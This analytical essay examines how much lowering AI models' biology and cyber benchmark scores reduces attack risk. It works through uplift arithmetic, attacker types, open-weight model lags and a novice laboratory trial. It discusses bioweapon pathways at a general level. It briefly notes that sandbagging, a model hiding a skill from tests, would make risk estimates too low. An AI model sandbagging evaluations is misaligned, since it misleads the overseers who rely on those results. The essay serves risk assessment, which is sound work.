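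No treatment of this model can do better than 25%, because the attacker can always carry on without it. In general, the largest possible fall is:

1 − (chance of success without the model ÷ chance of success with it)

Uplift therefore limits how much risk a developer can remove by lowering a score. If the model doubles an attacker's chance of success, the developer can remove at most 50% of the risk, and if it multiplies the chance by ten, the limit is 90%. Help at several stages compounds, so if a model raises the chance of success at each of three stages from 60% to 80%, the limit is 58%.

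The attacker's chance of success "without the model" has to be their chance with whatever they would use instead. If a rival model would give them a 78% chance of succeeding at the stage, the developer can remove at most 2.5% of the risk, rather than 25%.

The same treatment looks better when measured as a share of the harm that *AI* adds. Going from 80% to 70% removes half of the added harm, and going to 60% removes all of it. This is a reasonable measure for a developer who wants to know whether its own product makes things worse. The fall in the total is the relevant number for someone who wants to know how likely an attack is.

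#### A threshold

Some of the help a model gives may be all or nothing. Suppose an attack works with any model that scores at least 35% on a test and fails with any model that scores less. A treatment that lowers a model's score from 60% to 40% would not change the risk, but a further drop of only six points, to 34%, would remove all of the help.

Real attacks probably don't share one sharp threshold. Attackers differ in skill and targets differ in difficulty, so lowering a score would stop some attacks before others, and risk would decline in many small steps. The threshold can also depend on the attacker's budget. Anterola and colleagues note that success in the simulated network rises with the number of tokens the model may use, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with more.

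The first three examples start from a success rate in part of an actual attack, which is more informative than a benchmark score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to real outcomes. When a score falls from 60% to 40%, nobody can tell from that alone which of the four examples it resembles.

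### Where independence fails

The retry calculation assumed that the tries are independent. But an attacker may fail the second time for the same reason as the first, for example because the model's information about the target is wrong or because the attacker can't follow the model's instructions.

In the extreme case, half of all attackers succeed on their first try and the other half never succeed. The average chance per try is still 50%, but ten tries are no better than one. If a weakened model cuts the share of attackers who can succeed from 50% to 35%, overall success drops by the full 30%, instead of about 1%. The same test result fits both cases, because an average success rate doesn't show whether failures come from bad luck or from a fixed limit on what some attackers can do.

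When teams differ in skill, an attack's overall chance of success is higher than the product of its stages' average success rates. If half of all teams are skilled and succeed at each of two stages 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, each stage has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but 41% of attempts succeed at both stages, because the teams that pass the first are mostly skilled and usually pass the second too.

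The chain therefore needs *conditional* chances. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%, and the chance of passing the second after passing the first is 82%, so the chance of passing both is 41%. Multiplying conditional chances gives the exact result even if the stages aren't independent. But conditional chances are hard to get, because a researcher who tests a separate group of novices on each stage will measure only the average for each, which is 50%. Murray and colleagues say that a model of an attack can account for the dependence between stages by including the attacker's skill as a common cause of success at several of them, although they kept their own cyber models simpler.

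Murray and colleagues also point out that poor elicitation or sandbagging would make every risk estimate based on the test results too low. They expect this possibility, if included, to matter more than any other number in their models. It is a particular problem for score-lowering, because a treatment that only hid a skill from the tests would appear to reduce the risk on every pathway that uses the skill.

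### When the number of attempts changes

All four examples held the number of attempts fixed. This may be their weakest assumption, because the formula multiplies everything else by the number of attempts, which, unlike a probability, has no fixed upper limit.

In the example with one helped stage, the chance of success drops by 25% if the developer removes all of the model's help. If the number of attempts grows by a third over the same period, perhaps because other tools have become cheaper, the two changes cancel out. If attempts triple, risk rises to 2.25 times its earlier level. The treatment still helped, because risk would otherwise have tripled, but someone looking only at the number of attacks would see it rise.

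The 25% limit assumes that the same people attack with or without the model. If some people would attack only with its help, the comparison without AI has to include fewer attempts as well as a lower success rate, and lowering the score could reduce risk by more than 25%. For example, if half of the would-be attackers gave up without the model and the rest were 25% less likely to succeed, risk would fall by 62.5%.

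Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, though they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. If so, the method will tend to understate the benefit of a treatment that makes attacks less likely to succeed. The size of this effect depends on how attackers judge their chances. Someone who has never seen a benchmark result may be deterred only by failing, or by hearing that others failed.

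Automation might weaken the link between the number of attempts and the number of people making them. Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attacks from AI as a fraction of today's number, but they warn that this estimate may be too low if models can run attacks by themselves. One person could then launch orders of magnitude more attempts than a human team, limited by the model's ability and the computing power available. A treatment that stopped a model from running attacks alone could therefore reduce risk far more than its effect on the success rate of any single attack would indicate.

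A developer's decisions can also affect the number of attempts. If a company publishes a model's parameters because of a lower score, when it would otherwise have kept them private, more people can use the model, with fewer restrictions. Anterola and colleagues assume, without direct evidence, that publishing the parameters doubles the harm compared with offering the same model to the public through the company's service. On that assumption, a treatment that cut the chance of success by 25% but led the company to publish the parameters would increase the harm from the model's users by 50%.

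### Weighting failures by how often people ask

For ordinary harmful requests, there is at least some data on how often people make them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use:

weighted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. The last column below converts the weighted frequencies into failures per million queries.

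| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are about four points apart, but the estimated failures differ almost tenfold. Getting the model to refuse every request for violent or extremist content would prevent about 1,200 failures per million queries, the same number as reducing its failures on sexual content by just over a tenth. The first change would look far bigger on a benchmark that gave the two categories equal weight.

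Differences in use between products matter in the same way. The paper also tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with US teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the paper estimates that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mostly because it assumes that ChatGPT has 59% of the relevant use and Claude has 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure and don't count injuries, but they show that a failure rate is a poor guide to total harm without data on use.

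Weighting by frequency still leaves out severity. A single useful answer to a violent extremist could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. Of the 210 benchmarks the paper reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

To include severity, the paper estimates the financial loss from failures, using copyright as its example. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of jailbreak requests for copyrighted material. The paper assumes that 1% of queries are such requests, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a court case or payment, and that a medium-sized service receives 3.65 million queries a year. With a typical court award of about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

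Halving the failure rate would halve this estimate, but the other numbers could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. The 1% figure covers jailbreaks on all subjects, because the paper found no reliable figure for copyright alone. If one jailbreak in ten concerned copyright, the expected cost would fall by 90%. The estimate also uses a typical award, $31,600, but expected harm depends on the average, which a few awards in the millions of dollars would raise well above that figure.

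Weapons are a harder case for this method than copyright or sexual content. Requests from people who seriously intend a biological attack are presumably so rare that a sample of a million queries might contain none, and the weighted frequency would then be zero however unsafe the model's answers were. A determined attacker also rephrases a request until something works, so their queries aren't a random sample. For such attacks, the relevant figures are how many people try and what share of them get a harmful answer after all their retries.

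## Who is the attacker, and what else could they use?

Attackers differ in the skills and resources they lack. If a model's virology score fell from 60% to 40%, a novice could lose much of the help available to them, while it could make no difference to a government with its own laboratories. Leaving aside harm that AI agents start on their own, four kinds of attacker matter here: a novice acting alone, a trained scientist, an organised group and a state.

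A novice lacks almost everything needed for an attack, including knowledge, practical skill, a laboratory and the judgement to spot a wrong answer. Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that about one in a thousand people without a science or engineering degree could make a virus in a laboratory. The laboratory work is probably what limits novices, and a lower score makes that work harder only to the extent that the model would have coached them through it. Still, novices depend on the model more than anyone else does, and they may not know which paper to give it when its own knowledge falls short. They would therefore find a lowered score the hardest to work around, though they are also the least likely to succeed.

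A trained scientist has the skills, the laboratory and often the materials for an attack, but usually doesn't want to hurt people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history. Investigators attributed those letters to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Writing in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2022), Audrey Kurth Cronin names knowledgeable insiders with questionable motives among the most significant new sources of biological attacks. A hostile scientist may need specialist knowledge from outside their own field. Recent models outscore leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model might well supply knowledge the scientist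 lacks. Lowering the model's score would remove that help, but a scientist is also the person most able to find the right paper and paste it into the prompt.

An organised group can hire skilled people and divide the work, but it may struggle most with tasks outside the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and planned to release it as an aerosol. According to Transformer, its members instead punctured plastic bags of the liquid with umbrella tips on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They killed 14 people, whereas an aerosol could have killed hundreds or more. A virology test doesn't cover this kind of delivery problem. Most biological evaluations concern designing and producing a pathogen, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. A model whose virology knowledge has been removed might still help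 a group disguise its DNA orders or choose where to release a pathogen.

A state with a weapons programme already employs people with the relevant expertise. Fear of retaliation, or of infecting its own population, is more likely to hold it back. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, notes that weapons developers have often chosen agents that don't spread, such as anthrax, because they are easier to control. A commercial chatbot's score has almost no bearing on any of this. It may also matter little for the state-backed proxies on Cronin's list, if their sponsor can supply the expertise.

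Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who argue that AI companies' focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. If they are right, virology scores are more informative about lone attackers, who already get the most attention, than about states and terrorist groups.

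### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Nelson had earlier worked on a way to compare these attackers. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or from the handful with a great deal. They treat an attack as a chain of independent steps and give each actor a level of "power", roughly its skill and resources combined. The number of actors drops steeply as power rises, following a power law. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. For a chain of n steps, this gives:

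successful attacks at a given power ∝ number of actors with that power × (their chance per step)^n

The result depends mostly on the exponent. In an invented example with only two levels of power, 10,000 weak actors complete each step 10% of the time, ten strong actors complete each step 90% of the time, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
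|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

When an attack requires six steps, the ten strong actors account for nearly all of the danger, although the weak ones outnumber them a thousand to one. When it requires two, the weak actors account for far more of the danger than the strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson similarly found that the likely perpetrator is powerful, but that weaker actors quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls.

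An AI model could shift the balance between weak and strong actors by making steps easier rather than fewer. If it raised the weak actors' chance from 10% to 30% at all six steps, their expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 7.3, passing those of the strong. If it helped with only the three steps that depend on information, the weak actors' expected successes would reach just 0.27. If the same model also raised the strong actors' chance at those three steps from 90% to 95%, their expected successes would rise from 5.3 to about 6.3. In this example, the model's help with those three steps makes a weak actor 27 times as likely to succeed and a strong one only 18% more likely, yet strong actors account for more than three quarters of the added successes. A developer who removed that help would therefore mostly prevent successes by experts, even though a study of novices would have shown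 a far larger relative increase.

The example gives every step the same difficulty. When the steps are unequal, according to *Who Should We Fear More*, the hardest one does most to limit everybody. Montague thinks one step is harder than the rest by a factor of tens of thousands or more, namely finding out whether a new organism will actually spread. How a pathogen spreads depends mostly on the hosts and their behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from the genome, and testing it takes slow, expensive work outside the controlled conditions of a laboratory. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could build a new agent with global effects. In that case, taking virology out of a chatbot would do little about the worst outcomes, because AI doesn't help with the step that matters. (Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that weak actors make up the bulk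 of the danger, which is close to the reverse of their result for long chains.)

Montague argues for his figure rather than measuring it, and the argument applies to *new* agents. Someone who rebuilds the 1918 influenza virus starts with a pathogen that has already spread around the world. For familiar pathogens, he argues that defenders would recognise them and know how to respond, which should reduce the damage. But the damage could still be very large. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people.

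### Whose uplift matters more?

One reason to worry about experts first is that they should benefit from improving models well before novices do. An expert knows what to ask, notices a bad answer and may be missing only one or two pieces, while a novice is missing dozens. If developers wait for a study in which novices succeed, they may keep releasing models that already give experts dangerous help. History also points towards people with training, including the graduates who ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work. An expert's attack would probably do more damage, too. In the essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries mainly about malicious but otherwise average people, but he adds that AI may let people with expertise cause destruction on a larger scale than they could before.

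The argument for focusing on novices starts with how many of them there are. Righetti's model includes about 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory experience and about 220 million other people. If one person in a million in each group wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be about 220 such people without the training and probably none with it. The shortage of attacks by scientists suggests that they lack motive, which a better chatbot doesn't supply. On this view, past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and claims that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, the blogger jefftk likewise expects the skill and resources needed for an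 attack to keep falling until different people start to try.

Righetti's estimates help show how both sides could be right. He compares today's baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan the attack. The last two columns below multiply the number of people in each group by the share who could make the virus and by his estimate of how many would try in a given year.

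| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus, baseline → with AI | Attempts by capable people per 1,000 years, baseline | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 9 | 18 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 6 | 132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 2 | 40 |

At the baseline, PhDs make about half of the capable attempts. With AI, they make less than a tenth, and most of the attempts come from graduates, who are neither novices nor experts in the usual sense. If a developer could return the two less-trained groups to their baseline, capable attempts in the AI scenario would fall by 86%, compared with 5% if it returned only the PhDs to theirs.

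That seems to favour the novice side, but the "with AI" column describes a threshold that models may not have crossed. At an earlier stage, when AI had doubled only the PhDs' ability, PhDs would make about 70% of the capable attempts. Righetti also assumes the same death toll whoever starts the epidemic. If a PhD's attack killed ten times as many people, PhDs would cause about half of the expected deaths even in the "with AI" column.

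The table shows one person's central estimates and leaves out his allowance for the authorities stopping some attackers, so it is better for comparing groups than for judging the total. Righetti's total for the yearly chance of such an epidemic goes from 0.15% to 1.0%, and the 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. None of these estimates includes attacks by states.

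### Marginal risk, and the choice of comparison

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow, so the figure depends on which tools are used for comparison. In an invented example, a novice's chance of getting through a stage of an attack is 10% with the internet, 15% with last year's models, 29% with a rival's open-weight model and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the internet, 15 compared with last year's models and 1 compared with the rival's model.

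Comparing a model with the internet shows the effect of AI as a whole, while comparing it with an older model shows the effect of the latest advance. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a good reason to compare it with what people can already download, since withholding it would not remove those alternatives. But that comparison can hide a gradual rise. If each new open-weight model raises a novice's chance of success by two points over the best earlier model, and each developer considers two points immaterial, then after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points and nobody has reported a material increase.

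Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to assess Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Under its safety framework, Reflection rates a model "Limited" if it doesn't materially expand the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models. It gave Beam that rating for biological weapons.

Part of the evidence came from a trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. An outside firm recruited people with no background in science or engineering and no more than undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with both models' names hidden behind aliases. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with help only from their assigned model. An expert checked each plan for 14 weighted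 elements. These checks made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the stages in order.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and that the trial covers one pathogen and no laboratory work. It describes the result as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3 in this setting.

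Reflection also concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", but the trial can't establish this. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the trial didn't measure what either model added to it. The sample is also too small to rule out the most important possibility, that a minority of novices get a lot of help. If a quarter of all novices could score above 50 with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. With Kimi K3, one person in ten did score above 50.

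The two models' benchmark results make the trial harder to interpret. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of concern, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%, about twice SecureBio's expert reference score of 31%. Yet the group using Beam averaged 0.4 in the trial, while the group using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6. Chance could explain that gap, but so could refusals, since Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests on another SecureBio test and Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. If refusals explain the Beam group's lower marks, Beam's safety advantage is fragile, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

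### How long does a lower score hold?

If a company lowers the score of a closed model, one available only through the company's own service, an attacker may be able to wait for an open-weight model with the same skill. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

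The four-month lag is an average over general skills, and the lag for a dangerous skill could be quite different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be closer to eight months.

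For some knowledge, open-weight models have already caught up with closed ones. Reflection ran the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on 13 open-weight models, and even the lowest scored 48%, well above the expert reference. People have already downloaded those models, and no developer can recall the copies. Removing the same knowledge from a closed model now would inconvenience an attacker but wouldn't stop them from getting it.

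Lowering a score can delay attackers' access to a skill when the skill is new, only closed models have it, and some developer will eventually publish it. Suppose the skill adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe in each year that attackers can use it. A four-month delay then avoids about a third of a percentage point of risk once, which is only about 3% of the total over ten years. The delay is worth more if defenders use the time, for instance to improve screening of DNA orders, and less if a rival's closed model offers the same help in the meantime.

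Preventing access is much harder, because an attacker who can compare models will choose the most helpful one. Even if Reflection had removed everything Beam knows about human pathogens, the best score among the 13 models would have dropped only from 61% to 60.7%, the score of GLM-5.2. Five of the models were within a point of each other. To keep a *new* skill from attackers, every developer that could build a model with that skill would have to leave it out of the models it publishes, and either remove it from its closed models or guard it well there. If even one developer failed to do so, attackers who looked for the skill could still find it.

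Not all attackers will look for another model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so using it privately means renting hardware or finding a company that hosts it. An organised group would easily manage either. Someone acting on impulse might ask the chatbot already on their phone and give up when the answers are useless. A single developer's lower score could help against that person even if no other developer follows.

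## Do high biology scores make novices better in the laboratory?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If that advantage carries over to laboratory work, a novice with such a model should succeed at tasks that a novice without one would fail. A developer who lowers the model's score might then remove that help, though there is less help to remove if the advantage doesn't carry over.

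Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so although they were novices in the laboratory, many knew some biology.

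All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and then an independent statistician randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post in them. One group of 77 people could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could not use any language models. The researchers provided versions of these models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so these filters can't explain a poor result.

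Over eight weeks, participants came in for 39 sessions of four hours each and worked alone. Three of their five tasks formed the "core" of the trial:

- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing;
- molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA in a specified way;
- virus production, which means getting cells to make a virus, in this case a harmless one.

Together these tasks model the route from a genetic sequence to a virus. The other two tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to work out which equipment to use and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as time allowed.

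Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before the assessment. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the work began, so they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

### What happened

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would turn up about three times in four (P = 0.759).

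Most of the individual tasks leaned the other way, as the completion rates from Active Site show.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Cell culture provides the strongest evidence that the models helped. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, on average. These results call for some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent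 tests of a useless tool would produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time.

The researchers also broke the later four tasks into 22 smaller steps. Each of these, except the final step of cloning, was reached by a larger share of the group with AI models. (Active Site counts the steps differently in its summary and reports 16 of 17, rather than 21 of 22.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a modest early lead can show up again at each later step. Still, a statistical model of how far people got gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

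The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They designed the pooled analysis after they had the main result, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned one. It suggests that models probably helped a little, but the intervals include everything from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than a doubling.

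Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the fourteen also completed the cloning task, compared with five of the nine. If the two skills had been independent, only 2% or 3% of each group would have completed both tasks. The actual rates were about two to three times that, presumably because some people are good at laboratory work in general. The headline comparison of four against five therefore depended on whether a handful of able people completed the cloning task.

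### What 153 people could and couldn't show

The result surprised subject-matter experts and superforecasters, who had predicted in a survey that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the group without. The researchers had chosen the number of participants by assuming an even larger gap, 40.4% compared with 18.8%.

Both groups had so few successes that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Given five successes in the group without models, the group with models would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the researchers' test. Even if the models had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been significant.

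Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect a ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so starting from a success rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 12%, and a ratio of 3 means about 17%. If models had raised the success rate to 12%, the trial would probably have failed to detect the improvement.

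So "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the models had no effect, but the trial does rule out the gap that forecasters expected. They predicted that the models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of 7. They were also badly wrong about how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. They may still have been right that the models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, because the interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

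The ratio matters more for estimating the effect of lowering a score. Active Site compared having models with having none, which is a bigger change than any reduction in a score. If models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.32, removing them all cuts that chance by 24%, because 1 − 1/1.32 is 0.24. At the top of the interval, 2.35, the cut is 57%. At the bottom, models lower the chance of success, so removing them would raise it. A developer who lowers one model's score while rival models stay available should expect a smaller effect than these figures. The figures also apply only to models from mid-2025 and people like those in the trial.

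The 5% and 7% also do not measure the share of novices who could build a dangerous virus. The participants had a working laboratory and didn't need to buy anything. They did the tasks separately, without having to combine the products into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, especially cloning. According to Active Site, the virus itself is also easier to make than influenza. These conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But the participants had only 156 hours, roughly four full-time weeks, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker could take a year.

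### Why didn't the scores carry over?

One explanation is that the tests leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Experts write the questions and describe the problem in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice that something looks wrong and find words for it. Some of the skill is visual or physical, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, as one would expect if they mainly needed to see the techniques performed.

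Another explanation is that the models could have provided enough help, but the novices couldn't elicit it. In a METR article, one of the trial's authors stresses that a trial like this measures the model's ability and the user's ability together, so it may understate what practised users could do. Two in five of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have given the model a lot of useful information. Novices using models on the Virology Capabilities Test also scored far below the models alone.

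Evidence from inside the trial only weakly supports this second explanation. Neither people who used the models more nor people who uploaded more images did significantly better at cell culture. The estimate for heavier use was positive but very uncertain. The comparison was also not randomised. People whose cells keep dying will probably ask more questions than people whose cells are fine, which could hide a real benefit from heavy use.

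A third possibility is that the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones.

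Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and they have different consequences for a developer. If the tests don't measure the skill that matters, lowering a test score removes something novices weren't using. If novices can't extract a model's knowledge, that knowledge is dangerous mainly when more capable people use the model, or will become dangerous as people get better at using models. If the models' answers were wrong, a more accurate model would be more dangerous, and a higher score would indicate that danger to the extent that the test measures accuracy on the same problems.

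### Reading the notebooks

Cloning can help separate these explanations because part of it is done on a computer. Before starting the lab work, a participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. These choices take no manual skill, and a good model with the right information should be able to make them.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five people who knew what to use still failed, which makes a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

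Researchers at SecureBio and the think-tank RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and recorded what each participant used in their last attempt. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had requested several pieces at once, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the group with models |
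|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed had plans that could not have worked, however well they carried them out. Among the 29 whose plan was sound, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

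#### Why 41% is an upper estimate

Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that hands-on success "could be as high as 41%", because the 29 people with a sound plan were not a random sample. Whatever helped them choose correctly, such as patience, some background in biology or a habit of checking the model's answers, probably also helped them in the laboratory. If none of the other 31 could have done the practical work, the success rate for all 60 would be 20% (12 people). If those 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29, it would be about 31%.

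Looking only at the last attempt could also push the figure up. Someone might choose the right parts, make a mistake in the practical work, wrongly blame the parts and switch to different ones. The reanalysis would count that person as having chosen wrongly, although the original failure was in the practical work. The sample was also only 29 people, so allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

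The breakdown covers only the group with models. Knowing how often novices choose badly without AI would require the same breakdown for the internet group. In the transcripts, models frequently gave incorrect advice. But the two groups had similar success rates at cloning, so the models may have led people into errors they would have made anyway.

#### What better advice could have changed

If we generously assume that perfect advice would have given all 60 people a sound plan and that 41% of them would then have succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the group, compared with the actual 16%, and it would have looked like substantial uplift over the internet group's 18%.

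Better advice about cloning would still not have raised completion of the whole core sequence to the forecast 27%. Only 14 participants with models produced the virus, so even if all of them had also completed the cloning, the rate would have been 18%. Wrong advice can explain a large part of the disappointing cloning result, but something else held people back in virus production. It might have been other bad advice, clumsy technique or a lack of time, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin.

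The reanalysis makes the model's ability look more important than the headline result suggested, since correct answers at one step might have doubled the success rate. But the ability needed there was ordinary cloning, which students and researchers use for harmless work. A developer who tried to lower the model's virology score by filtering out hazardous virology would probably leave most of that ability in place. A filter broad enough to remove it would make the model much less useful to biologists.

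### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The trial bears on an older debate over whether people can learn laboratory work from text. Many specialists have taken comfort in the belief that they can't, because biology is a craft that depends on tacit knowledge. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Somebody has to understand why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, and a textbook alone doesn't teach that.

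Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that the expert judgement needed for this last skill is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

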